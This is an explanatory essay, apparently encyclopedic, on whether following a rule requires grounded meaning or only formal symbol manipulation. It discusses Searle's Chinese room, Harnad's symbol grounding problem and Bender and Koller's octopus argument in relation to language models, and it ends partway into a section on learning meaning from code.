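# Does following a rule require grounded meaning, or only formal symbol manipulation?

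## What it means to follow a rule, and what "formal" and "grounded" mean

In its simplest form, a rule is a general instruction that ties a kind of action to a kind of situation: if C, do A. People follow rules when they add numbers, play chess or apply a shop's refund policy. Philosophers of language and mind have disagreed about what this involves since Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Computers sharpened the disagreement because they can do what a rule requires while responding only to the shapes of the symbols in their memory. Some philosophers count this as following the rule, while others think that a follower has to grasp what the rule means. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now act on rules written in ordinary English, so researchers can test part of the dispute by experiment.

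### Following a rule and acting in accord with it

To follow a rule is to behave as one does because of the rule. Something can also act in accord with a rule, behaving as it requires whether or not the rule plays any part in producing the behaviour. A thermostat, for example, acts in accord with the rule that the furnace should be on when a room is below 70 degrees and off when it is above 70. But the rule is nowhere inside the device, as Harnad (1990) pointed out in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. In older thermostats, a metal strip just bends as the air cools and closes a switch.

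A person can act in accord with a rule without following it. Someone who has written 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and continues with 12, 14, 16 acts in accord with the rule "add 2", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022). The same numbers also accord with the rule "list the even numbers below a million". Boghossian (2008) points out in *Epistemic Rules* that any behaviour conforms to infinitely many rules, and that it would be absurd to hold that a person follows all of them. A person can also follow a rule without acting in accord with it. Someone whose rule is to answer every email immediately may overlook that a message calls for an answer, or try to reply and make a mistake, and still be following the rule. People do not necessarily follow a rule just because others can judge their conduct by it. A man who bins a charity's envelope unopened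 may deserve criticism under some moral rule without having any policy about envelopes.

Following a rule therefore means acting because of it, and most of the dispute is about what kind of "because" this requires. Boghossian imagines that a malicious scientist, who has accepted the email rule on his behalf, programs his brain to answer messages on receipt, like a zombie. The rule now helps cause every reply, yet Boghossian denies that he is following it, since it is not his reason for replying. His account of a person's rule-following has four parts. The person has accepted the rule; this acceptance sets the standard by which an action is correct or incorrect; it explains the action; and it "rationalizes" the action, meaning that the action is reasonable given what the person has accepted, even if the rule is a bad one. A calculator that adds meets the first three conditions, in a thin sense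 of "accepted", but fails the fourth because it does not act for reasons. Boghossian is willing to call this sub-personal rule-following, which one might also ascribe to a brain as opposed to its owner.

Reiland (2024), in *Rule-Following II*, describes rule-following as being guided by something general that also sets a standard the agent can fail to meet. A disposition, meaning a standing tendency to react in a certain way, does not provide this guidance, because it determines only what the agent will do. A thermostat has only dispositions, so on this account it does not follow rules.

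Harnad and Müller would agree about the thermostat but disagree about whether a computer running a stored program follows rules. The disagreement is easy to miss because both sides take their vocabulary from Wittgenstein. For Harnad, what matters is whether a rule is explicit in a system or only implicit in its behaviour, and a stored program is explicit. Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, reads the same distinction as one between understanding a rule and not understanding it, and concludes that a computer does not literally follow rules. Given a certain state and input, its switches change and an output results, much as a vending machine takes coins and releases a can.

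### What "formal" means

Harnad's notion of an explicit rule belongs to a definition of a symbol system, which he assembled from earlier work on the foundations of computing. It has eight parts. In plain words:

1. There is a stock of physical tokens, such as marks on paper or electrical states, whose shapes are arbitrary.
2. Explicit rules govern what happens to the tokens.
3. The rules themselves consist of tokens and strings of tokens.
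4. What happens to a token depends only on its shape and never on its meaning.
5. The processing consists of combining and recombining tokens.
6. Some tokens are atomic: they have no smaller tokens as parts.
7. Others are composite strings built from the atomic ones.
8. The whole system, with all its parts and rules, admits a systematic interpretation, so that a reader can take its strings to stand for objects or describe states of affairs.

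A small example shows the definition at work. Take three letters, a, b and x, and three rules for rewriting strings of them:

- Rule 1: replace "xa" with "axx".
- Rule 2: replace "b" with "ax".
- Rule 3: delete "a".

Each step uses the first rule on the list that applies anywhere in the string, at the leftmost place where it fits. The process stops when no rule applies. Given the input "bab", Rule 1 does not apply, so Rule 2 replaces the first b with "ax", which gives "axab". Rule 1 now applies and gives "aaxxb". Rule 2 then replaces the remaining b, which gives "aaxxax". Two more uses of Rule 1 produce "aaxaxxx" and then "aaaxxxxx". Only Rule 3 now applies, and using it three times deletes the a's and leaves "xxxxx".

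Anyone who can tell the three letters apart can do this without knowing what it is for. The procedure converts binary numbers into tally marks. If b stands for the digit 1, a for the digit 0 and x for a single stroke, the input is 101, which is binary for five, and the output is five strokes. Rule 1 does the arithmetic by doubling a stroke each time an "a" moves left past it, just as a binary digit doubles in value with each place further to the left.

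Formal symbol manipulation means transforming symbols by explicit rules that depend only on the symbols' shape and arrangement. In a later restatement, *Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024) explains that "shape" here means the shape of the symbol, not of the thing it stands for. The letter x, for example, does not resemble a quantity.

The thermostat fails the test even though people can interpret what it does. No part of it stands for the furnace in a way that would let the same part appear in a different rule about furnaces. Harnad therefore treats the seventh and eighth criteria, compositeness and systematic interpretability, as decisive, and they rule out a single piece of behaviour that happens to look like a rule.

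Some think this definition is too demanding. Harnad records a suggestion by Paul Kube that the second and third parts might exclude some Turing machines, the idealised computers on which the theory of computation rests, and might start a regress. In the example above, the instruction to try the rules in order is not itself one of the three rules, and writing it down would call for a further instruction on how to read it. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis*, goes much further and makes most of the traditional properties optional. On his view, a symbol need not combine with others or designate anything, and any system with even minimal, atomic symbols is a symbol system of some sort. Harnad had argued long before that anyone who drops one of the eight criteria loses the connection with the formal theory of computation and keeps only a metaphor. The strict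 definition is more useful for the question of rule-following, because under it the claim "this machine merely manipulates symbols" can be false of some machines.

### Where meaning comes in

The rewriting rules belong to syntax, which concerns the shapes of symbols and their permitted arrangements. Reading "bab" as five belongs to semantics, which concerns what symbols mean. Syntax does not determine semantics. Müller's example is the exclusive-or gate, a simple switching circuit whose output is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. An engineer can read the same switching as logic ("one or the other, but not both") or as arithmetic (the last digit of the sum of two binary digits).

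Semantics covers two parts of a word's meaning. One is what philosophers call its inferential role, which is what follows from it and what it follows from. The other is reference, the relation between the word and the thing or kind of thing it picks out. The blogger jacktlab illustrates the difference in *Chess pieces, dog smells, and the symbol-grounding problem*. Someone who knows how a rook moves, how many each side has and where they start knows all there is to know about what "rook" means, and could play with coins or thumbtacks instead of carved pieces. But a person could learn every sentence containing the Mandarin word for dog, and the correct Mandarin reply to every question about it, and still not know which animal it refers to. Most written policies contain both words that work rather like "rook", such as "unless" and "at most", and words that work like "dog", such as "customer"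 and "shoe".

The remaining distinction is between borrowed and intrinsic meaning. Müller observes that when a pocket calculator displays "844$", this means something to the person holding it but nothing to the calculator. The display's meaning is borrowed, like that of the words in a closed book. A person's thought that the rent is 844 dollars has intrinsic meaning, because it needs no onlooker to interpret it. Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by matching shapes, is meant to show that formal manipulation alone yields only borrowed meaning. Harnad uses "grounding" for what would make a symbol's meaning intrinsic, a connection between the symbol and what it stands for that does not depend on an outside interpreter. A system that could pick out horses by sight and apply the word "horse" to them would have the beginnings of such a connection.

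"Formal" describes how a system processes its symbols, and "grounded" describes how those symbols relate to the world. A system can therefore be both, although people often use the terms as opposites. Harnad proposes a hybrid model of the mind in which strings of symbols combine by rule while the simplest symbols are tied to perception. A system could also be neither formal in his strict sense nor grounded, and language models may be an example.

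### How a rule reaches a language model

Suppose a shop wants a language model to apply the policy "Customers may return shoes within 30 days". Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. The model encodes each token as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model then updates these vectors based on one another through a mechanism called self-attention, so that the vector for "return" reflects the shoes and the 30 days. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats these steps until the answer is complete.

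Training determines how the vectors interact. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes the basic procedure. The model predicts the next token in a passage of existing text. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to make that token more probable in that context. Over hundreds of billions of words, tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with vectors that lie close together. So before the model is given the shop's policy, its vector for "return" already reflects how people have used the word and what return policies usually contain. The model may apply the policy that the familiar words usually suggest instead of the one it was given. This risk is separate from the question of grounding, because a human clerk whose words are well grounded can make the same mistake.

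A developer can deliver the policy to the model in two ways. The first is to put it in the prompt, the text that the model receives along with the customer's request. This leaves the weights unchanged, and the policy's tokens can influence each step of the answer. The second is to train the model further on the policy's text, on examples of correct verdicts or on human ratings of its replies. This changes the weights, and the model may then behave as the policy requires without any of the policy in the prompt.

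The second route, like the thermostat, raises the question of whether a system follows a rule or merely acts in accord with it. An engineer who opens up the trained model will find billions of numbers and no line about shoes, but the model may still be doing more than acting in accord with the policy. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* (Li, 2025) cites research that found identifiable algorithms in the weights of small networks trained to do modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face). When the policy is in the prompt, by contrast, the rule is written out in symbols, but there is no explicit instruction for applying it, because the weights determine how the model does that.

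For this reason such a network is not obviously a symbol system in Harnad's sense. Its vectors are not arbitrary in the way the letters a, b and x were, because, as Coelho Mollo and Millière stress, patterns in language have shaped them. Its weights are not rules written in tokens. Harnad also held in 1990 that neural networks fail the seventh and eighth criteria, because their patterns of connection cannot be separated and recombined according to a formal syntax. He was writing about the small networks of the 1980s, and whether his conclusion applies to present models is an open question. On Rosenbloom's looser definition, the discrete tokens at the input would probably be enough to make a language model a symbol system. Even if it is not one, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that its vectors face much the same problem of borrowed meaning.

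An obvious objection is that a language model is a computer program, every computer program is equivalent to some Turing machine, and a Turing machine manipulates symbols by their shape. In one footnote, Harnad allows that if simulated networks can do everything real ones can, then connectionism (the study of the mind through neural networks) is just a special family of symbolic algorithms. But in another he insists that what a network does as a network is independent of what it runs on, since a computer can simulate silicon without silicon's properties being those of computation. The blogger jacktlab takes the second view and adds that brains may also be computationally equivalent to Turing machines, in which case the equivalence cannot show that a system lacks understanding.

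The second line seems better, and Müller's account of levels helps to explain why. The same machine can be described physically, syntactically in terms of tokens and algorithms, or symbolically in terms of what the tokens represent. The chips that run a language model do carry out explicit instructions on bits, but those instructions are about multiplying and adding numbers, not about shoes or returns. The shop's policy is a rule about shoes and returns, and nobody has written down rules at that level for how the model gets from policy to verdict. Calling the whole process "mere symbol manipulation" is accurate about the hardware but leaves open how the model handles the policy.

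### Two questions

Whether a language model follows a rule therefore involves two questions. The first, a philosophical one, is what following a rule requires of anything, including a person. An explicit rule that explains the behaviour might be enough, or the rule-follower might also have to act for a reason, use words tied to the world, or belong to a community that corrects mistakes. The answer is not obvious even for simple addition, because Kripke's sceptic doubts that any fact about a person determines which rule that person is following.

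The other question, what language models do when someone gives them a rule, is empirical. Li remarks that a model is in one sense always following a single enormous rule, which turns input into vectors, multiplies them by large matrices many times and produces an output. For some inputs this rule reduces to a simple one such as addition, and the task is to find out when and why. Schools test children on arithmetic and manufacturers test chips without first refuting the sceptic. An experimenter can likewise test a model by changing the wording of a rule and checking whether the model's verdicts change as they should.

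## Searle's Chinese room and the view that rules must be understood

The American philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument that explicit rules can produce perfect behaviour without any understanding. He first published it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) as an argument about language, and later applied the same idea to rules, claiming that people follow them in a way that computers do not.

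### The room

Searle's target was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Most readers will say he did not eat it, although the story never mentions this. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained a representation of what people generally know about restaurants. Searle used the name "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program literally understands such stories, and that the program explains how people understand them.

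To test this view, Searle imagines doing the computer's work himself. He knows no Chinese and sits alone in a locked room. People outside pass him a batch of Chinese writing, and then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with further English instructions for choosing which Chinese symbols to hand back. He identifies every symbol by its shape alone. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, the English rules a program, and his own output answers. In time his answers become indistinguishable from those of a native speaker.

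The same people also give him stories in English, and he answers questions about them as any English speaker would. His answers in the two languages look equally good from outside, but he understands the English stories and none of the Chinese, even though he does everything with the Chinese that the computer does. Searle concludes that if running the program does not make him understand Chinese, it cannot make a computer understand it either, because the computer has nothing that he lacks. A better program would not change this, since it would only give him more rules to follow.

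Searle is more cautious about whether programs explain human understanding. He admits he has not shown that formal symbol manipulation plays no part in it, and claims only that nobody has given a reason to think it does.

### The argument in premises

In his book *Minds, Brains and Science* (1984), Searle turned the thought experiment into a general argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives its three premises:

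1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantic content nor sufficient for it.

It follows that running a program is neither what having a mind consists in nor enough by itself to guarantee one.

Searle uses the room to support the third premise, though he also calls this premise a "simple logical truth" (Searle, 2002). The premise is hard to deny for the formal systems that logicians study. For example, nothing in the earlier rules for a, b and x makes b stand for the digit 1.

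William Rapaport, a philosopher and AI researcher, rejects the third premise. In *To Think or Not to Think* (1988), his review of the book, he argues that a symbol gets its meaning from its links to other symbols, including internal representations that the senses produce. Linking symbols to symbols is still syntax, so he thinks syntax can be enough for understanding. But the network of symbols he describes also has causal links to the world at its edges. If the symbols need those links to mean anything, their meaning depends partly on something other than shape and arrangement.

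Other critics attack the first premise. They argue that a stored program may be pure syntax, but a running computer is a physical system in which one state causes another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports David Chalmers's parody of Searle's argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The parody shows that an abstract description and the process that carries it out can have different properties. But Searle could accept this, because following the recipe with sand instead of flour does not produce a cake. He thinks that the material matters for minds too, and that a program does not specify the material.

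### Two sets of rules

The man in the room understands the rules written in English but not those written in Chinese. Suppose an English rule requires him to hand out one squiggle whenever he sees another. He knows what "whenever" and "hand out" mean, and he acts because of what the rule means. Now suppose the Chinese text is the shop's policy, "Customers may return shoes within 30 days", and the question is whether a customer may return a pair after 40 days. He hands out the Chinese symbols for "no" by following the English rules.

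The man in the room has followed the rule book and acted in accord with the policy, but it is less clear that he has followed the policy. Its symbols helped cause his answer, because different symbols would have led him to a different entry in the book. But he doesn't know there is a policy, a shop or a shoe. So someone can act "because of" a written rule by responding either to the shapes of its symbols or to its meaning. Anyone who thinks that rules must be understood will count only the second as following the rule.

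Searle explicitly took this view in 1984, in reply to the argument that computers and humans must work in a similar way because both follow rules, computers when they process information and humans when they think. As Rapaport quotes him, humans are guided by the "content or the meaning of the rule", while computers "only act in accord with certain formal procedures". Two rules might describe a person's behaviour equally well even though the person follows only one of them.

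Searle (1997), in *The Explanation of Cognition*, developed the claim with the example of driving in England. He follows the rule "Drive on the left", and its content helps cause him to drive there, even after he has stopped thinking about it. In a British car, the rule "Keep the steering wheel nearest to the centre line" would predict the same behaviour, but he is not following that rule. Searle adds that the rule sets a standard of success and failure for the driver, who can become conscious of it, has the concepts in which it is stated, and can choose to break it. Other considerations can also override it, as when he swerves around a pothole.

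Searle's dog Ludwig catches tennis balls as they bounce off a wall, and a cognitive scientist might say he follows an unconscious rule about angles of reflection, air resistance and the elasticity of the ball. Such a rule may describe what Ludwig does, but Searle doubts that it guides him, because Ludwig could never become aware of it and has none of the concepts in it.

Searle's point about the steering wheel does not by itself distinguish people from machines. The two driving rules give different results in a French car, where the wheel is on the left and the second rule would send the driver to the wrong side of the road. Two programs, each containing one of the rules, would also behave differently there. Rapaport makes a similar reply to the 1984 version, arguing that a computer may be running one of two equivalent rules and can also store which rule it is using and what the rule is for.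 To keep his distinction, Searle therefore has to show that the stored rule works through its shape in the computer and through its content in the person.

He tries to show this by arguing that computation exists only relative to an observer. A stone that falls off a cliff obeys the law S = ½gt², where S is the distance fallen, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the time. A person with a stopwatch can use the stone to calculate the height of the cliff, but the stone is not calculating anything. Searle thinks the same is true of a pocket calculator, whose electrical changes are a computation only for the people who use it. On this view, a computer follows its own program only if someone interprets it as doing so.

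The comparison between a computer and a stone is convincing about meaning but less convincing about rules. A computer has a stored program, and changing that program changes what the machine does next. This is a physical fact about the computer whether or not anyone is watching, and a stone has nothing equivalent. Rules may therefore cause a computer's behaviour even if the computer doesn't understand them.

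### The systems, robot and brain simulator replies

Searle had presented the room to AI researchers before he published it, and the article answers their objections. According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese even though he does not. The reply challenges the step from "the man does not understand" to "nothing here understands". If that step fails, the room no longer supports the third premise.

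Searle responds by having the man memorise the rules and symbols and do all the calculations in his head. The whole system is then inside him, and he still understands no Chinese. Some critics reply that a subsystem within him might understand it. Searle answers that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He also objects that if a suitable input, output and program were enough for understanding, we would have to say the stomach understands too.

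This rejoinder assumes that no part of a person can understand something that the person does not. The philosopher David Cole, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, gives a reason to doubt this. If someone asks the room in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the replies will not describe Searle or express his memories or opinions. If anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is someone else, whose beliefs come from the program, and Searle's own ignorance is then irrelevant. This seems right, but it leaves open whether any such person exists. Searle is also right that the main reason to think so is the quality of the answers, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough.

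Rapaport draws on his own experience to defend the systems reply. He learned to use a new microcomputer by following printed directions for "opening windows" and "editing" without understanding them. He came to understand them once he had memorised them and the steps had become second nature. But Rapaport could presumably see the windows opening on his screen, while the man who memorises the Chinese rule book never sees what the symbols refer to, such as a hamburger.

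The robot reply starts from this difference. Its defenders accept that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, so they need not reject any of the three premises. They argue that the same computer would understand if it controlled a robot that could see, move about and hammer nails. Searle first points out that they concede his main claim by adding causal relations with the world to the manipulation of symbols. He then puts the room inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from a television camera, and some of the symbols the man hands out move the robot's arms and legs, but he knows neither fact and to him they are just more symbols.

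According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that a man shuffling symbols in a robot's head may provide the wrong kind of connection between symbols and things, but this doesn't show that every connection would fail. This is a fair criticism of Searle's second point, though defenders of the robot reply must still explain what the right connection is. Harnad accepts Searle's conclusion about pure symbol systems and tries to explain the right connection with his account of grounding.

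The brain simulator reply is a more direct attack on the third premise. In it, a program reproduces every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain while that person reads a story. If the speaker understands the story, it seems arbitrary to deny that the machine does. Searle responds by having the man use a rule book to operate the valves on a set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The right answers come out, but neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. Searle concludes that the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to cause mental states, which is what matters.

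Searle's evidence is weaker with the water pipes than in the original case. The man only turns taps, so we would not expect him to understand the stories even if the system did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument now rests on the intuition that waterworks cannot understand. Paul and Patricia Churchland, two philosophers who study the brain, warn against trusting such intuitions. They imagine someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and decides that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. Light does consist of them, but a hand moves the magnet far too slowly to produce visible waves.

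The Churchlands agree with Searle that a program like Schank's understands nothing. They think the brain does not manipulate symbols by rules, and that a network of many simple units working in parallel might succeed where the room fails. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle replies by imagining a gymnasium full of English speakers who each carry out a small part of the work. He finds it obvious that neither the individuals nor the group would understand Chinese.

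### Boden's English reply

Most of these replies are about whether anything in the room understands Chinese. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, points out in *Escaping from the Chinese Room* (1990) that the man in the room must understand English, because he could not run the program without understanding the rule book. She infers that running a program always involves some understanding, at least of the program's instructions, whether a person or a machine runs it.

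The understanding Boden has in mind is very limited. The man could forget 99 per cent of his English vocabulary without any effect on his work. In the passage reproduced in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Problem Set 04*, she explains that he has no use for "restaurant" or "chlorophyll", but may need "find", "compare", "two" and "window". He must also understand conditional sentences, and very probably negation and some way of saying that one thing comes before another. This fragment of English corresponds to the programming language of a computer that does the same job.

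The reply rests on Boden's view that learning a language means setting up causal connections between words and the world, and between words and the mental procedures for interpreting them. An instruction in a programming language has connections of the second kind, because it makes the machine do something. Boden had earlier written that this gives a program a "toehold in semantics". Ron Chrisley defends a similar position in *Weak Strong AI*, arguing that a computer can achieve some cases of understanding solely by running a program.

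If Boden is right, a computer does follow rules in a modest sense, because it responds to its instructions as someone who grasped them would. But her argument moves from the man in the room to the machine, and that step is questionable. The man runs the program using English he learned before he entered the room. A computer has no reader inside it, and each instruction causes the next change in its circuits. Searle had already remarked that we may say an automatic door "understands instructions" from its photoelectric cell, but not in the sense in which he understands English. Boden needs to explain how a computer's response to an instruction differs from the door's response to its cell. She can reply that a computer's instructions combine, so it can carry out long conditional sequences it has never run before. That difference is real, but someone who doubts that the door understands anything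 may also doubt that added complexity is enough for understanding.

One can also question whether the man's understanding is essential. In *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs*, Rapaport (2020) holds that neither human computers nor computing machines need to understand what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions people employed as "computers" in wartime codebreaking, who worked through Alan Turing's instructions without needing to know what the procedures were for. But they did have to read the instructions, so these cases are stronger evidence against the need to understand a program's purpose than against Boden's view. Understanding an instruction also cannot always consist in consulting another instruction, or nobody would ever begin, a regress that Wittgenstein made famous.

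Even if the reply succeeds, it supports little of what strong AI claims about machines. Understanding "compare" and "if" in the rule book does not help the man understand the Chinese word for "hamburger". Nor does it help him understand the Chinese word for "if" in the shop's policy, because the policy is part of the text he processes, not part of his instructions.

### A language model in the room

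In 2001 the computer scientist Robert Damper could dismiss the thought experiment because a program that conversed like a Chinese speaker was science fiction. Language models have removed that objection, and one can easily replace the program in Searle's room. The man's book would then contain the model's billions of weights and English instructions for multiplying and adding. Working out each token by hand would take him an extremely long time, and he would learn no Chinese.

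In the original version, Schank's programmers wrote their information about restaurants by hand, so the man's book would contain entries for restaurant stories even if he could not recognise them as such. In this version, which uses a language model, the only explicit rules he follows are those of arithmetic, so the English reply would show at most that the machine understands multiplication. This makes the systems reply more important, since any grasp of the policy would have to belong to the whole process.

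A model's own statements about whether it understands are not much evidence either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2024 exchange in which ChatGPT said it understood English words and readily explained the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger". But when asked whether Searle's argument applied to it, ChatGPT also said yes, and denied having any genuine comprehension. The man in Searle's room could give either answer in Chinese by following a suitable rule book, without knowing that anyone had asked about understanding.

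### What the argument shows if it succeeds

Even if every reply fails, the argument does not show that machines cannot think. Searle says that we are machines ourselves and that an artificial device with the right causal powers could think too. He treats it as an empirical question whether silicon or some other material has those powers. He claims that nothing understands solely because it runs a program, which leaves open that a particular computer understands for some other reason. Applied to rules, the argument implies that using a program to apply a policy correctly does not guarantee that anything has grasped what the policy means. This affects whether the system is following the policy only if following a policy requires grasping its meaning, and the room does not establish that. Someone who thinks that an explicit rule with the right effects is enough can agree that the man understands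 no Chinese and still say that the room follows the policy.

Searle also stipulates that the Chinese answers are as good as a native speaker's, so no test of behaviour can refute him, however difficult it is. One objection is that we have only behaviour to go on with other people too. He replies that the question is what we attribute to people when we say that they understand, not how we know that they do. That distinction is reasonable, but if two systems apply every rule identically in every situation, the understanding that one of them lacks makes no difference to anyone who relies on their verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that "real" understanding would then be undetectable and irrelevant to the purposes for which we use language. Searle can answer that the content of a rule does help to cause a person's behaviour, and that a different cause may produce the same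 effect in a machine. To tell which cause is present, we would have to look inside the system and know what to look for, but he does not say how a brain gives a rule its content.

A model's mistakes do not support Searle, because the man in his room always answers correctly without understanding Chinese. If a chatbot refuses a refund that the policy allows, the mistake may reveal a gap in its training or a confusion about a particular word, but a system with no understanding at all could have avoided it with a better program.

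## The symbol grounding problem and the view that words must be tied to the world

Harnad asks how any system's symbols could have intrinsic and not just borrowed meaning, which he calls the symbol grounding problem. It generalizes the question that Searle left open.

### The dictionary argument

Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. If she already speaks another language, he considers the task difficult but perhaps not hopeless, since cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages in a similar way by drawing on their first language and their knowledge of the world. But if she has no language at all, he thinks she cannot succeed, because each definition would only lead her to more meaningless symbols. He thinks a purely symbolic model of the mind is in this second position.

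In his reply to Searle, Fodor did not say which connection to the world would give symbols their meaning. Harnad thinks finding that connection is nearly the whole problem of explaining cognition. He therefore rejects the version of the robot reply in which engineers finish a symbol system and then plug in a camera.

A larger dictionary would not help either. In a reply to critics, *Vector Grounding*, Harnad (2023) explains that the problem with definitions is circularity rather than incompleteness. This is less decisive than it sounds, because a circle of definitions still has a structure. The cryptologists' success suggests that once a reader knows what a few symbols mean, their relations to the others narrow down what the rest could mean. So it matters how many symbols need a connection from outside the circle, and what kind of connection is enough.

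### Harnad's hybrid model

Harnad's own proposal starts with people's ability to tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are, and their ability to identify an animal as a horse and not a mule. He thinks these two abilities need different internal representations.

To compare horses, a person needs only what Harnad calls iconic representations, which are analog copies of the shapes that horses cast on the retina. These are no use for identification because there are too many and they blend into one another. Identification requires a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from things they might be confused with. People learn most of these features by trial and error. *Language Writ Large* gives the example of a castaway whose only food is mushrooms, some of them toxic, and who has to learn from the consequences of eating them which features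 matter. Harnad suggested in 1990 that neural networks could do this kind of learning.

Neither kind of representation is a symbol, and the name "horse" is at first just a response that the animal triggers. It becomes a symbol when it can combine with other names to state which things belong to which categories. If "horse" and "stripes" are both grounded, the string "zebra = horse & stripes" inherits their grounding. Someone who had never seen a zebra could then recognise one from this description.

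Harnad calls the first route direct grounding and the route through definitions indirect grounding. He and his colleagues have estimated how much direct grounding a language needs. They treat a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each defining word to each word it helps define, and look for the smallest set of words that breaks every circle of definitions. A tiny dictionary might define "large" as "not small", "small" as "not large", "boulder" as "large stone", "pebble" as "small stone" and "stone" as "what boulders are made of". Someone who has learned "small" and "stone" from experience can work out the other three. *Language Writ Large* puts the number for real dictionaries at about 1,000 words, and many different sets of that size would do. The count leaves out words such as "not" and "if", because they have no referents and formal rules can describe their use. Harnad warns that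 children do not learn a language by grounding one such set and defining everything else, and that they need far more direct experience than the minimum.

### Why grounding also changes the processing

Harnad holds that grounding changes how symbols are processed as well as giving them meaning. In his model, the system manipulates symbols partly according to their arbitrary shapes and partly according to the "shape" of the icons and features attached to them. He regards the second, sensory constraint as primary.

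Suppose someone swaps the symbols for "horse" and "cow" throughout a purely formal system, in both its rules and its stored statements. The system will work exactly as before, because only the pattern of the symbols matters. Harnad's system also connects those symbols to detectors for horses and cows. If someone made the same swap there but left the detectors alone, the system would call a striped cow a zebra.

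Grounding affects how a system applies a rule. If the rule is "open the gate for zebras", a formal system must receive another symbol indicating that a zebra has arrived, while a grounded system can check by looking. The grounded system's processing is therefore not strictly formal. Harnad concludes that such a system has no separate symbolic level that could be run elsewhere, as a computer's software can. He admitted in 1990 that he knew of no formal analysis of systems like this, so his proposal is a sketch.

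He proposed two tests for whether a system's symbols have intrinsic meaning. The system must meet his eight criteria for a symbol system, and it must be able to discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. He added that passing both would not guarantee subjective meaning, in the sense that there is something it is like for the system to understand.

### Harnad on language models

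In recent writing, Harnad applies the same test to language models and thinks they fail it completely. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad (2025) distinguishes two versions of the Turing test, which asks whether a machine's performance is indistinguishable from a person's. The verbal version, T2, covers only what the machine can do with words. T3 also requires a robot that can do what people do with the things the words refer to. He accepts that language models pass T2 but considers it cheating, because they use an enormous amount of text written by people whose words were grounded.

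Harnad argues that definitions can ground new words only for a learner who has already grounded some words directly, so a model has neither direct nor indirect grounding, however many definitions it has read. It can still provide indirect grounding to someone else. A child who knows what horses and stripes are can learn what a zebra is from a chatbot, just as she could from a book, because the defining words only have to be grounded for her.

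An anonymous correspondent objected that models resemble blind people, who know a great deal about colour from what sighted people tell them. Harnad answered that blind people understand these descriptions because enough of their other words are grounded in what they can touch, hear and do. This answers the comparison well, because a text-only model has no other senses. But it also shows that a person can understand a word without directly experiencing its referent.

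T3 seems too demanding a test of whether a particular word is grounded. By Harnad's own account of the zebra, a machine that reliably sorts horses from other animals and combines the word "horse" with others has much of what grounding requires, even if it cannot tie a shoelace. Harnad resists giving credit for partial success. In *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek* (2025), a conversation with a chatbot, he dismisses "hybrid" as a weasel word and says that a model joined to a less capable robot would just be a toddler robot with a dictionary, but a toddler's words are grounded, within their limits.

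### The octopus

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller brought the grounding problem into the debate about language models with *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, whatever its size. They use "form" to mean any observable realisation of language, such as marks or sounds. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, in particular what a speaker intends to communicate.

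Bender and Koller imagine two people, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages without seeing what they talk about. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. This works for a while, until a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and begs for advice. Bender and Koller predict that the octopus will fail at this point, because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick.

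The prediction is the weaker part of the argument. *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (Gubelmann, 2024) recounts Magnus Sahlgren and Fredrik Carlsson's point that most people would be no use against a bear either, and nobody concludes that they don't understand English. Gubelmann adds two more islanders, C and D, who are experts at fighting off bears with sticks and talk about nothing else. An octopus that had listened to them for long enough could give A excellent advice without ever having seen a stick. The original octopus lacked relevant text, but today's models are trained on plenty of text about bears.

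The remaining claim is that the octopus would not know what it was saying even if its advice saved A's life. Bender and Koller are then in the same position as Searle, whose man in the room also gives perfect answers. Their argument depends on their initial definition of meaning, so someone who defines meaning by use will not accept it.

### Formal limits on learning from text

Bender and Koller also considered a program that has to learn what a programming language means by reading source code, without ever seeing it run. Critics replied that real code contains clues to its meaning. Programmers write tests such as "x = 3; assert x == 3", which check that two expressions have the same value, and they usually expect these tests to pass.

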